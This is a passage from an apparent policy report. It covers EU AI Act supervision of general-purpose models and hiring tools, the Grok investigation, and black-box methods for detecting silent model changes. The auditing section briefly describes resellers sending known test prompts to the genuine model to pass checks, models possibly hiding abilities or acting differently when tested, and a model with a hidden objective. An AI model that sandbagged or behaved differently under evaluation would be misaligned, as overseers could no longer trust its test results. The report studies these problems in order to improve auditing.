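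The bank cannot complain anonymously, but the Commission promises to treat its complaint confidentially. Individuals who work with model companies or with providers or deployers of AI systems may be able to use a separate whistleblower tool, which allows anonymous reports.

The channel probably does not cover a refusal to sign the written agreement, because the Commission's page limits it to infringements of Articles 53 to 55 and the duty to have an agreement is in Article 25. Article 89 refers more broadly to any infringement of the Act, so the bank could argue that its complaint is admissible. But Article 89 is in the part of the Act on supervising model providers, which favours the narrower reading. The bank would be safer complaining about inadequate documentation under Article 53 and mentioning the refused agreement as background.

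### If the bank fine-tunes the model

So far the bank has used the model as it came. Suppose it now trains the model further on its own past applications and hiring decisions. Its duties for the recruitment tool change immediately, because it now has training data of its own and can no longer skip the questions about where that data came from, who labelled it and whether it contains bias. Past hiring decisions are a risky source because, if the bank's recruiters used to favour graduates of certain universities, the model may learn to do the same.

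Under the European Commission's guidelines, the bank also becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

The amount of computation is roughly proportional to the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) multiplied by the amount of training data. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token. Suppose the original model has 100 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

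- The original training took 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. One third of this is 3 × 10²⁴.
- The bank has 200,000 applications of about 1,500 tokens each, or 300 million tokens. It trains the model on them three times, which makes 900 million tokens.
- The fine-tuning takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 9 × 10⁸ = 5.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.006% of the original training.

The bank would need more than 5,000 times as much computation to reach the threshold. With the same three rounds of training, that would take about 1.1 billion applications. The size of the model does not change this result, because a model with 8 billion parameters takes less computation to fine-tune but has a threshold that is lower by the same proportion.

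The bank may not know how much computation the original training took, because that figure is in the documentation for authorities. If the bank cannot estimate it either, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. In the example, the threshold would fall about 90-fold, from 3 × 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²². The bank would still be at only 1.6% of the new threshold. But a company doing much more fine-tuning could become a model provider just because it didn't know a figure that the developer knows.

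It may also be unclear who modified the model. If the bank uploads its data and the developer does the training on its own servers, the bank never controls the weights. Under the guidelines, control of the weights may be an important factor, but who modified the model is decided case by case.

Computation is a convenient but poor measure of how much a hiring tool has changed. Fine-tuning on 200,000 past decisions could substantially change which applicants get high scores while using a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original model. The high-risk rules on the tool therefore matter much more to applicants than the one-third rule. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present, and may revise its approach as fine-tuning grows.

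### Duties for data the bank has never seen

If a company crosses the threshold, its duties depend mainly on whether the original model carries systemic risk. The guidelines also describe a case where a company becomes the provider of someone else's model without modifying it.

| Situation | Duties as a model provider | Original training data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning below the threshold | None | The original developer remains responsible |
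| Fine-tuning above it, ordinary model | Documentation of the changes; copyright policy and public summary for the new data | No need to describe it |
| Fine-tuning above it, model with systemic risk | The same, plus notifying the Commission, testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting incidents and securing the model | No need to describe it, but its effects may matter to the risk assessment |
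| Building an EU product on a model whose developer has clearly excluded the EU market | All the duties of a model provider | Must publish a summary of it |

For an ordinary model, the limits are sensible because the modifier describes only what it added. An auditor would need the public summaries from the original developer and the modifier, and could still find gaps in both.

The duties for models with systemic risk are much harder to fulfil. The guidelines limit the documentation duty to the modification, but do not limit the testing and risk-reduction duties in the same way. The Commission reasons, correctly, that the original developer cannot foresee how a large modification will change the risks. But the modifier may not know what dangerous material the original training included, and would have to test the modified model or get the developer's help to find out.

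The last situation could arise if a software firm outside the EU builds a recruitment tool on a model whose licence forbids use in the EU, but sells the tool there anyway. Under the guidelines, the software firm counts as the model's provider. It would have to publish a summary of training data it had never seen, and the model's developer might have little reason to help because it had excluded the EU market.

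## A national authority investigating a system whose model it cannot reach

Suppose that in March 2028 a woman applies for a job after three years at home with her children. A CV screener that went on sale that January gives her 41 points out of 100. A friend with the same qualifications and no career gap gets 72. She complains to her country's market surveillance authority, the body that checks AI systems once they are on the market. According to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026), such an authority can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. But only the Commission supervises the company that trained the model behind the screener.

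### What the authority can demand from the software firm

The authority would probably start with the software firm's documentation and data, to which Article 74(12) gives it full access. These should show how the screener works, which CVs the firm tested it on and what the firm found about bias. It is unsettled whether this right of access extends to the model company's training data.

The EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, also lets the authority inspect without notice and obtain samples under a cover identity. Article 74(5) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows it to use both powers remotely. For example, an official could subscribe to the screener as an invented employer and submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the career gap.

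Source code is harder to get. Under Article 74(13), the authority must make a reasoned request, must need the code to assess the screener, and must have exhausted its other checks or found them insufficient.

In this case, the firm's code could show whether its programmers wrote a rule that deducts points for any gap longer than a year. If neither the code nor the instructions to the model mention gaps, the cause is probably in the model. The code can't reveal much more, because it may do little except send text to the model company and read a number from the reply.

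The authority may not need to know the cause. The software firm must be able to show that its screener meets the requirements, so if a gap lowers the score by 20 points in repeated tests and the firm can neither justify nor correct this, the authority can order it to fix the screener or withdraw it.

The investigation is more likely to get stuck if the model has changed. Suppose the model company replaces its model in May and the authority runs its tests in June. The new version gives career gaps no special weight. The software firm still has a record of the 41 points, and its logs may show that other applicants with gaps also scored low, but those applicants differed in other ways too. The firm cannot rerun the old model or find out whether the model company knew about the problem.

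### The 30-day route through the AI Office

Under Article 75(3) of the Act, as amended, a national authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request for information about a general-purpose model (European Commission, *Article 75*). It can do so if it cannot conclude its investigation of a high-risk system without that information and has made "all appropriate efforts" to obtain it. The AI Office must then supply relevant information without delay, and within 30 days at most.

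An authority whose own tests already prove that the screener breaks the rules does not meet the first condition, because it can conclude its investigation. It therefore cannot use this procedure just to learn why the model behaved as it did.

The Act does not define "all appropriate efforts". A cautious authority would ask the software firm for everything it received from the model company, then ask the firm to use its rights under their written agreement, and finally write to the model company.

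There is a reasonable argument that the model company would have to answer the authority. Article 74(1) applies the general market surveillance law to every operator listed in Article 2(1) of the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, in its marked-up text of the Act, that this list includes companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. The company could object that the general law concerns products, which Article 74 equates with AI systems, and that only the Commission supervises models. Even a refusal would help the authority, which could then show the AI Office that it had tried to get an answer.

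The AI Office must supply the information that it "considers to be relevant" to whether the screener is non-compliant, which may be less than the authority asked for. For example, it might send a list of model versions but hold back the model company's bias tests because they covered a different language. The authority knows the complaint better than the AI Office does, but it could hardly challenge this choice without having seen the tests, and Article 75 provides no appeal. The authority must also keep what it receives confidential, so the applicant may never see it.

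### If the AI Office does not have the information

The AI Office will often not know the answer. Its requests of August 2026 mostly concerned security, outside evaluation, monitoring and copyright, so the replies are unlikely to show how a model treats career gaps. The Office would have to ask the model company while the 30 days were running. If it took a week to write the request and gave the company three weeks to reply, it would have two days left to read the answer. Article 75 sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

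It is also uncertain which power the AI Office would use. A request under Article 91 must concern the model provider's compliance, but the authority wants information about the software firm's compliance. Yet Article 75(3) calls the authority's request one "by which access to that information shall be enforced", which suggests that the AI Office must do more than forward information it already has. Signatories of the Code of Practice have agreed to answer requests based on Article 75(3) as well as Article 91, so the uncertainty matters mainly for companies that have not signed.

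Article 75(3) also applies the general market surveillance law's rules on assistance between authorities in different countries. Under those rules, an authority that receives a request for information must make appropriate investigations to get it. This duty is the best argument that the AI Office cannot simply reply that it does not have the information.

The same rules allow the AI Office to refuse if the national authority has not shown that it needs the information to establish non-compliance, or if helping would substantially impair the AI Office's own work. Stan counted 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit, so the Office might often have to refuse on the second ground if requests came from 27 countries.

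### Asking the Commission to examine the model

Article 75(3) provides information, but the authority might prefer to have someone run the old model on its pairs of CVs. For this it could turn to Article 88(2) of the Act, which lets national authorities ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers where this is "necessary and proportionate" to help them with their own tasks. Those powers include evaluating the model.

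Article 88(2) sets no deadline and does not oblige the Commission to agree to a request. Even after a request, the Commission can evaluate a model only to assess the provider's own compliance or to investigate a systemic risk.

The authority would therefore have to reframe a complaint about a screener as a question about the company that made the model. It could suggest that the company knew of the bias and left it out of the documentation for integrators. If hundreds of employers use screeners built on the same model, it could also argue that the model poses a systemic risk, because the Act's definition includes harm to fundamental rights that spreads through the supply chain. But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to the abilities of the most capable models, and much simpler hiring software can also penalise a career gap.

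### Equality bodies

The applicant could take her case to an equality body, a public institution that deals with discrimination. Article 77 of the Act gives such bodies, and others that enforce fundamental rights law, access to information and documentation they need for their work. Each member state must publish a list of the bodies that qualify.

The Digital Omnibus changed how equality bodies get documentation. Under the 2024 wording, reproduced in *Article 77 Powers of Authorities Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler, 2024), an equality body could request documentation itself and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. It now has to go through that authority, which must respond without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer.

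This adds a step and makes the equality body depend on an authority that may be slow or may not exist yet. But the new wording covers "information" as well as documentation, and it no longer limits requests to the use of the high-risk systems that the Act lists. According to recital 36 of the Omnibus (in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*), equality bodies also keep any powers under other laws to question companies directly.

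If the documents do not establish whether there was discrimination, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of the high-risk system. The authority must organise them within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. The tests would show how the screener treats career gaps with its current model, but not with the version that scored the applicant.

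An equality body can't use the 30-day procedure itself, because only a market surveillance authority with its own investigation can ask the AI Office for information. If the authority has already received documents about the model, Article 77 probably entitles the equality body to see the parts it needs, under the same duty of confidentiality.

### What authorities can do before December 2027

The articles on these powers already apply, but most of them depend on the rules for high-risk systems, which don't apply to hiring tools until 2 December 2027. Before then, an authority that asked for information under Article 75(3) would have no high-risk requirement to check the screener against.

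Even in March 2028, the complaint could fail at once if the software firm had first sold the same screener in November 2027 and had not significantly changed its design since.

Authorities can already enforce the Act's prohibitions and transparency duties. The Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so a video interview tool that scores applicants on how enthusiastic they look would probably be unlawful today. A national authority could investigate it with its general powers and ask the Commission for help under Article 88(2), which is not limited to high-risk systems.

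An equality body can also investigate a hiring tool under existing discrimination law, and a data protection authority can do so under existing privacy law, if national law gives them the necessary powers.

### When the model company sells the screener itself

So far, the model and the screener have come from unrelated companies. If one company makes both, the national authority loses jurisdiction over most of the case. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems built on a model from the same provider or another company in its group. The same applies to AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one that has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and is supervised under the Digital Services Act.

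This applies to the companies that provide the system, and to a deployer only if it is the provider or belongs to the provider's group.

| Who makes the screener | Who supervises the maker | Who supervises an unrelated employer that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A firm unrelated to the model company | National authority | National authority |
| The model company | AI Office | National authority |
| A sister company of the model company | AI Office | National authority |
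| Any company, if the screener is built into a very large platform such as LinkedIn | AI Office | National authority |

The rule on shared ownership has exceptions for areas that usually have a specialised supervisor:

- products such as medical devices that come under EU product law
- critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply
- the administration of justice
- systems provided by police and border authorities
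- systems that financial institutions provide in direct connection with financial services

Under the last exception, if a bank trained its own general-purpose model and built a credit-scoring tool on it, the national financial supervisor would oversee the tool. The AI Office would oversee a recruitment tool built on the same model, because hiring staff is not a financial service. The tool described in the previous section, which a bank builds on another company's model, remains under the ordinary national authority.

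Fine-tuning could also change which authority supervises a software firm. If the firm modified a model so heavily that it became the provider of a new one, it would be the provider of both the model and the screener, and the AI Office would presumably take over from the national authority.

The arrangement makes sense for the model because the AI Office can question one company about everything from the training data to the score, and 27 national authorities do not have to do the same. The disadvantage is that the authority in the applicant's country can see how the employer used the scores but cannot investigate the company that produced them.

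### Four months for a reply

The national authority can ask the AI Office to take up the case under Article 75(2a). The authority needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect an infringement, and its request must identify the company, the facts and the provisions concerned. The authority sends the request through its country's single point of contact, an authority that each member state designates to deal with the Commission and the public.

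The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months it must state whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why not. If the Office investigates, it has no deadline for finishing. The national authority receives updates on major developments and the outcome of the investigation, without confidential information.

The national authority could therefore learn less about the model when one company provides both the model and the system. It may wait four months to hear whether anyone will investigate, whereas if the companies are separate, it may receive confidential information within 30 days and draw its own conclusions.

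Article 75a may help, because it separately allows a national authority to send a request if it merely "has reason to suspect" non-compliance. Oddly, such a request doesn't have to meet the conditions of Article 75(2a), but it also carries no right to a reply within four months. A cautious authority would probably cite both provisions. The applicant does not have to wait for either process, because the AI Office has opened a complaints tool for systems under its sole supervision, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

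Discrimination by a screener could count as a serious incident under the Act, because the definition includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A model company that sells its own high-risk screener must report such incidents to the AI Office, which passes the relevant information to the country where the company or its representative is based. For many American companies that is Ireland, and Article 75 does not provide for sending a copy to the applicant's country.

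### Stronger powers over systems than over models

*Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, on ai-act-law.eu, gives the AI Office all the powers of a national market surveillance authority over these systems, including the right to documentation and datasets under Article 74(12). The Office can order a company to provide access to an AI system, explain the system, and keep any data or documents the Office needs as evidence. It can also appoint outside experts and auditors.

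Some of these powers go further than those it has over model providers.

| | Provider of a model | Provider of a system under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The provider has to answer | It may ignore a "simple" request, but not one made by formal decision |
| Entering offices | No such power in Articles 91 to 93 | Allowed for premises in the EU; officials can copy records, question staff and seal rooms |
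| Maximum fine for a misleading answer | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| Daily penalties until the company complies | Mentioned, but with no grounds or maximum | Up to 5% of average daily turnover, for example for refusing an inspection |

A company with a yearly turnover of €300 billion averages about €820 million a day, so the daily penalty could reach about €41 million. These penalties are in Article 75c, which the European Parliament and Council added along with Article 75a. If a company blocks an inspection, the AI Office can get help from the national authorities and, where appropriate, the police. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's file.

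Oddly, officials can enter a company's offices to investigate a CV screener but not the model inside it. When one company makes both, officials inspecting the screener could find records about the model. Article 75a restricts the use of such records to the purposes of the Act, but the Act also covers models, so the AI Office could probably use them to investigate either one.

A company would object if the screener looked like a pretext. Recital 33 bars the AI Office from using a general power to get around the limits of a more specific one, and a court might apply the same idea here. A model company's weights and training data may also be on servers outside the EU, where officials have no right of entry.

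### Grok on X

The chatbot Grok is a case in which the model, the system and the platform were under common control. The provider of the social network X develops Grok and has been building it into the platform since 2024 to generate text and images and to add context to posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026).

In late 2025 and early 2026, X's users could get Grok to undress real people in photographs by typing a short request. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse were made and spread on X this way.

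The Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January 2026. The AI Act did not yet ban such systems. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) explains that Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists two questions about Grok: whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, including illegal content and gender-based violence, and whether X sent the Commission a separate risk report before it introduced Grok's functions.

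The Commission also extended an investigation of X that began in December 2023 to cover the platform's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act* reports that the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is helping because X has its EU establishment in Ireland.

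The Digital Services Act lets the Commission request information, interview people, inspect premises, and order a platform to provide access to its databases and algorithms and explain them. X could hardly respond that Grok's model belonged to an unrelated supplier whose documents it had no right to see, but the software firm behind the CV screener can truthfully say this about the model it uses.

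Even when a platform and other products have the same owner, the platform can dispute which of those products belong to it. Vergnolle found that X's three yearly risk reports never mentioned Grok. She argues that they should have, because each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a related system. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

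The investigation had not reached an outcome by 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. Investigations of this size often take years, so the delay alone does not show that the Commission has failed. But the Commission had strong powers, and the company it was investigating controlled all the relevant evidence, so lack of access to the model is unlikely to be the main reason for the delay. Vergnolle points to pressure from the US government to enforce the law less strictly.

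If the same thing happened today, the AI Office could also act under the AI Act. It would have sole competence over Grok on both grounds, shared ownership and integration into a very large platform. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers systems designed for this purpose and systems that can foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. It does not apply retroactively to last winter's images.

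Two recommendations in recital 32 of the Omnibus could make such a case harder. The first is that the assessment of an AI system in a very large platform should start from the platform's own risk reports, which would have been little use for Grok. The second is that the Commission should get the company's consent before using information from a Digital Services Act investigation in an AI Act one, or the reverse. Without that consent, the AI Office might have to ask X for Grok's internal test results even if officials investigating X under the Digital Services Act already had them. Recitals are not binding on their own, but Article 75a makes the second recommendation binding for information that the AI Office collects.

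### How many countries have a working authority

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites. The number has probably grown since. Besides a contact point, an authority needs legal powers and staff who can test an AI system.

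B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not designated a supervisor in early August 2026, so Danes had no national body to complain to. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the new ban on sexual images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Most other member states may have had at least some legal basis by then, since the members named only three countries.

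Belgium plans to give the central role to its postal and telecommunications regulator, alongside authorities for particular sectors. Digital minister Vanessa Matz said this takes more legal work because the country must formally appoint several bodies. Parliament had not yet passed the law or set a date for the vote.

The gaps also affect requests to the AI Office. A request under Article 75(2a) has to go through the single point of contact, so a country without one cannot properly use the four-month procedure. The 30-day route requires a market surveillance authority that has already investigated and failed to get the information. If a country has no such authority by December 2027, the applicant with the career gap could turn only to the courts or to an equality body with its own powers.

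## Testing a model from outside through its interface

An auditor without access to a model's weights or documentation can still send the model questions and study the answers. The national authority in the previous section could test the CV screener this way, but the model company had replaced the model before the tests began. An outside tester should therefore start by checking whether the service still runs the model audited earlier.

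### Names that stay the same while the model changes

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent update" for a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects its behaviour but that the company does not publicly disclose. The company may have changed the model's weights, a filter, the system prompt (standing instructions that users do not see) or the rule for choosing which model answers a request.

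Outsiders cannot count such changes directly, so Abraham and Bucknall measured what companies disclose. They scored nine model providers on 29 questions, such as whether customers can stay on an exact version of a model and whether release notes describe changes in behaviour. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23. Meta scored lowest, with 8, partly because outsiders could not fully inspect its service.

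| What an outsider would need | Providers that offer it |
|---|---|
| Version numbers or dates in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Published safety figures | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to fix an exact version | 5 of 9 |
| Notes on behaviour changes in existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 (the paper gives both figures) |
| A list of the versions behind general names | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9 |
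| A way to confirm that the service runs the tested version | 0 of 9 |

General model names are a particular risk for integrators. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in 19 months, so a software firm that used it would have received a series of different models without changing its own code. DeepSeek announced these releases, but the firm would have had to read the announcements to know that the model had changed.

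Even a detailed safety report may not identify the version of a model that a customer uses. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not specify which dated version produced its results, although customers could request one dated 7 August 2025. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version in a safety report, but some of the figures came from other internal versions.

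More precise labels are practical. The hosting company Replicate, for example, identifies each deployment by a hash, a code calculated from the deployment's contents that changes if they change. Customers still have to trust that Replicate runs the version it names, although special hardware could prove this, as a later section explains.

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague legal terms such as "material change" with three triggers:

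- If a change moves results on fixed capability or safety tests past a threshold, the provider must repeat its full evaluation.
- If answers to a large set of prompts drift past a threshold, it must update its documentation.
- If it changes a component such as a filter or system prompt, it must disclose this within a set time.

The last rule would help the firm behind the CV screener most, because it would learn of changes without having to detect them. The thresholds are harder to set well. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and acknowledge that providers could keep results steady on the chosen tests while behaviour changed elsewhere. Changing the tests regularly, or keeping some secret, would reduce this problem.

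### Comparing two sets of answers

Without such disclosure, a tester can look for changes by comparing answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical method for this:

1. Collect answers to a set of prompts from a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date.
2. Send the same prompts, with the same settings, to the service under test.
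3. Measure how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets.
4. Mix all the answers, divide them at random into two new sets and measure again. Many repetitions show how large a difference chance alone would produce.

Suppose an auditor asks the model behind the CV screener to rate the same CV "strong" or "weak" ten times in March and ten times in June. It answers "strong" eight times in March and twice in June. Pairs of answers from the same month agree 64.4% of the time, and pairs from different months agree 32% of the time. The distance between the two sets is 0.644 + 0.644 − 2 × 0.32, or about 0.65. If the auditor randomly divides the 20 answers into two new groups of ten, the chance of a distance at least this large is about 2.3%. By the usual 5% standard, she can conclude that the service has changed.

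With only five answers per month, four might be "strong" in March and one in June. Randomly dividing those ten answers into two groups of five would produce a difference at least this large about 21% of the time, so the auditor could not rule out chance, even though the proportions are the same. For longer answers, the method compares two texts position by position and counts the matching tokens.

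Anyone can obtain a reference for a model with published weights. For a closed model, the auditor usually has to save answers while the old version is still running. The national authority could use these saved answers to show that the model changed in May. To find out how the old version would score a new CV, it would need access to that version, which another company may still offer. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September, according to Abraham and Bucknall.

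Gao and colleagues tried the method on models they had altered, for example by quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through the new training data. Fine-tuning on code changed how a model continued Wikipedia articles, so a test can detect fine-tuning without using text like the training data.

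In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of the models Meta had published. Some differed as much as answers from another model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, had co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test, but the researchers shared no results with any of the companies before publication.

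### Cheaper tests and their limits

A company that wants to cheat can make smaller changes. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied substitutions such as compressed models and found that tests on text alone need many queries to detect them and may still fail. A company can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. In the CV example, if the model that answers "strong" 20% of the time handled one request in ten, the overall share of "strong" answers would fall only from 80% to 74%. The auditor would need about 770 answers from each month to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

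The conference version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls methods that use only software "fundamentally unreliable". It says the same of tests based on log probabilities, which express how likely each possible next token is according to the model. These numbers vary slightly even when a user sends the same request twice.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by averaging repeated measurements. They sent the letter "x", requested one token in reply and recorded the log probabilities. On 290 altered models, their method ranked an altered version as more suspicious than an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for model equality testing. It could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. They then checked 189 commercial services every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes.

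The result from Chauvin and colleagues does not fully contradict the pessimistic verdict, because they were looking for any lasting change in a service. New graphics processors can also change the log probabilities, so an alarm does not prove that the company replaced its model. Many services also do not return log probabilities. Of the services the team could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, only 23% did.

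Newer tests therefore rely on text again. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts for which two answers are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the model can noticeably shift its answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes comparing a service with a genuine copy of the model on the tester's own computer, so the test can't be used on most closed models.

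*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether companies that resell access to other companies' models supply the model they claim to. Language models asked to pick a random number or colour tend to favour certain answers, which differ between models. The test asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 5,000 stored answers from a trusted source. In trials on 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, it clearly separated genuine services from substitutes, even within one model family.

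| Method | What the tester needs | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing (Gao and colleagues) | Text answers | $146 a year, sampling hourly | Misses many small changes |
| Log probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues) | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year, sampling hourly | Many services do not provide them |
| Undecided prompts (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*) | Text answers | About a thirtieth of the next cheapest text-only method | The tester must first find suitable prompts |
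| Random choices (Miao and colleagues) | Text answers and a trusted source | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | New instructions can cause an alarm |

The last weakness matters most for a product like the CV screener. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but changed its instructions or settings. For GPT-6 Sol, every large change caused an alarm in every trial. Small changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, also often caused alarms for some models. The test therefore cannot distinguish a new model from a rewritten instruction.

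*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that passing a model equality test does not certify honest service, because the test covers only the prompts used. A reseller that recognises the test could send those prompts to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

A firm that tests daily at the 5% standard should also expect about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes, so it needs a stricter standard or a second test after each alarm. Even a real change may be harmless. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between how much a service's answers differed and how much its accuracy on programming tasks differed. After a confirmed alarm, the firm behind the screener should repeat its bias tests to find out whether the change matters to applicants.

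### The case against black-box audits

Detecting that a model has changed does not show whether it is safe or fair. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that questions and answers alone are a poor basis for judging either.

Their most important reason is that nobody can test more than a tiny share of possible inputs. Suppose 10,000 test CVs reveal no serious fault. At the usual 95% confidence level, the fault rate among similar CVs could still be as high as about 0.03%, or 300 faults among a million applicants. The tests would also reveal nothing about unusual inputs, such as a secret phrase that always produces a top score. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that results depend on how skilfully the evaluator prompts the model.

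White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient because an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would most affect the output, instead of trying inputs blindly. She can also fine-tune a copy of the model to see whether harmful abilities return. These methods are imperfect, especially for text, because she cannot change words in tiny steps as she can the brightness of a pixel. But they can find failures that ordinary-looking questions would miss.

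Casper and colleagues also warn that test results can mislead, because a developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. As an alternative, they consider examining the model's internal representations, for example to check whether it flatters users by adapting to their political views. Finding no trace of whether a user is conservative or liberal would be stronger evidence against such flattery than a set of neutral answers. This check would often be less conclusive in hiring, because a model that reads a first name will probably represent the applicant's sex internally. The auditor would still have to find out whether this affects the score.

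Like Punzi and colleagues, they also warn against relying on a language model's explanations of its own decisions. They add that a model's test answers do little to help a developer locate a fault, and that training the model on the failed examples may fix those cases without removing the cause.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that any meaningful audit requires at least black-box access. They point out that the same training data can produce models that behave very differently, so an auditor who examines only the data cannot tell how the finished model will behave. A black-box test gives direct evidence about the product in use. An authority could also compare ten competing CV-screening systems by sending them the same CVs, without understanding how each one works.

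The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that some audits need deeper access. Casper and colleagues accept that questioning a model is useful, and do not demand that companies hand over their weights. Whether black-box tests are enough depends mainly on what an auditor wants to prove. An auditor can use test CVs to show that a screener gives lower scores to people with career gaps, but not that it has no hidden faults.

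### Which audits need deeper access

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this distinction by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of a model's internals it could see.

| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger auditor |
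| Detect when a developer reports the answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internal values |
| Detect lies | Four large language models | A first layer of internal values; more queries and a larger auditor helped modestly |

The first result supports black-box tests for discrimination. A fairness auditor gained more from extra queries than from seeing inside the model, so deeper access is not always the best use of an auditor's effort. But these classifiers used only five pieces of information about each case, far fewer than a language model takes from a CV, so the experiment does not establish how many test CVs a real hiring audit needs.

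The second result supports Casper and colleagues, because it concerns a developer that manipulates the evidence. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which teams had to uncover a model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed.

Answers alone can reveal a difference, so Gao and colleagues found deviating services and Chauvin and colleagues found suspected changes without any company's cooperation. However, METR's tests of o3 could not rule out that the model was hiding its abilities, and models may behave differently when they detect a test.

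### Contracts, speed and cost

A tester may also need the provider's permission. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine model providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere's terms ban use "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", although it had one of the highest scores for disclosure. The other five, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, place restrictions on using their services to develop competing products.

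An auditor who checks a hiring tool for discrimination has a good argument that a clause against building rival models does not apply to her. But the provider can close her account before the dispute is settled. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A later section covers proposals to protect outside testers.

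Cai and colleagues list budgets and request limits among the practical obstacles. A bias test on the model itself usually costs little. An auditor who prepares two versions of each of 1,000 CVs and submits every version ten times would make 20,000 requests. At 2,000 tokens each, the input would total 40 million tokens and cost $80 at the September 2026 price that Miao and colleagues give for GPT-6 Sol, $2 per million input tokens. Short answers would add a few dollars. With a limit of 60 requests a minute, the test would take about five and a half hours.

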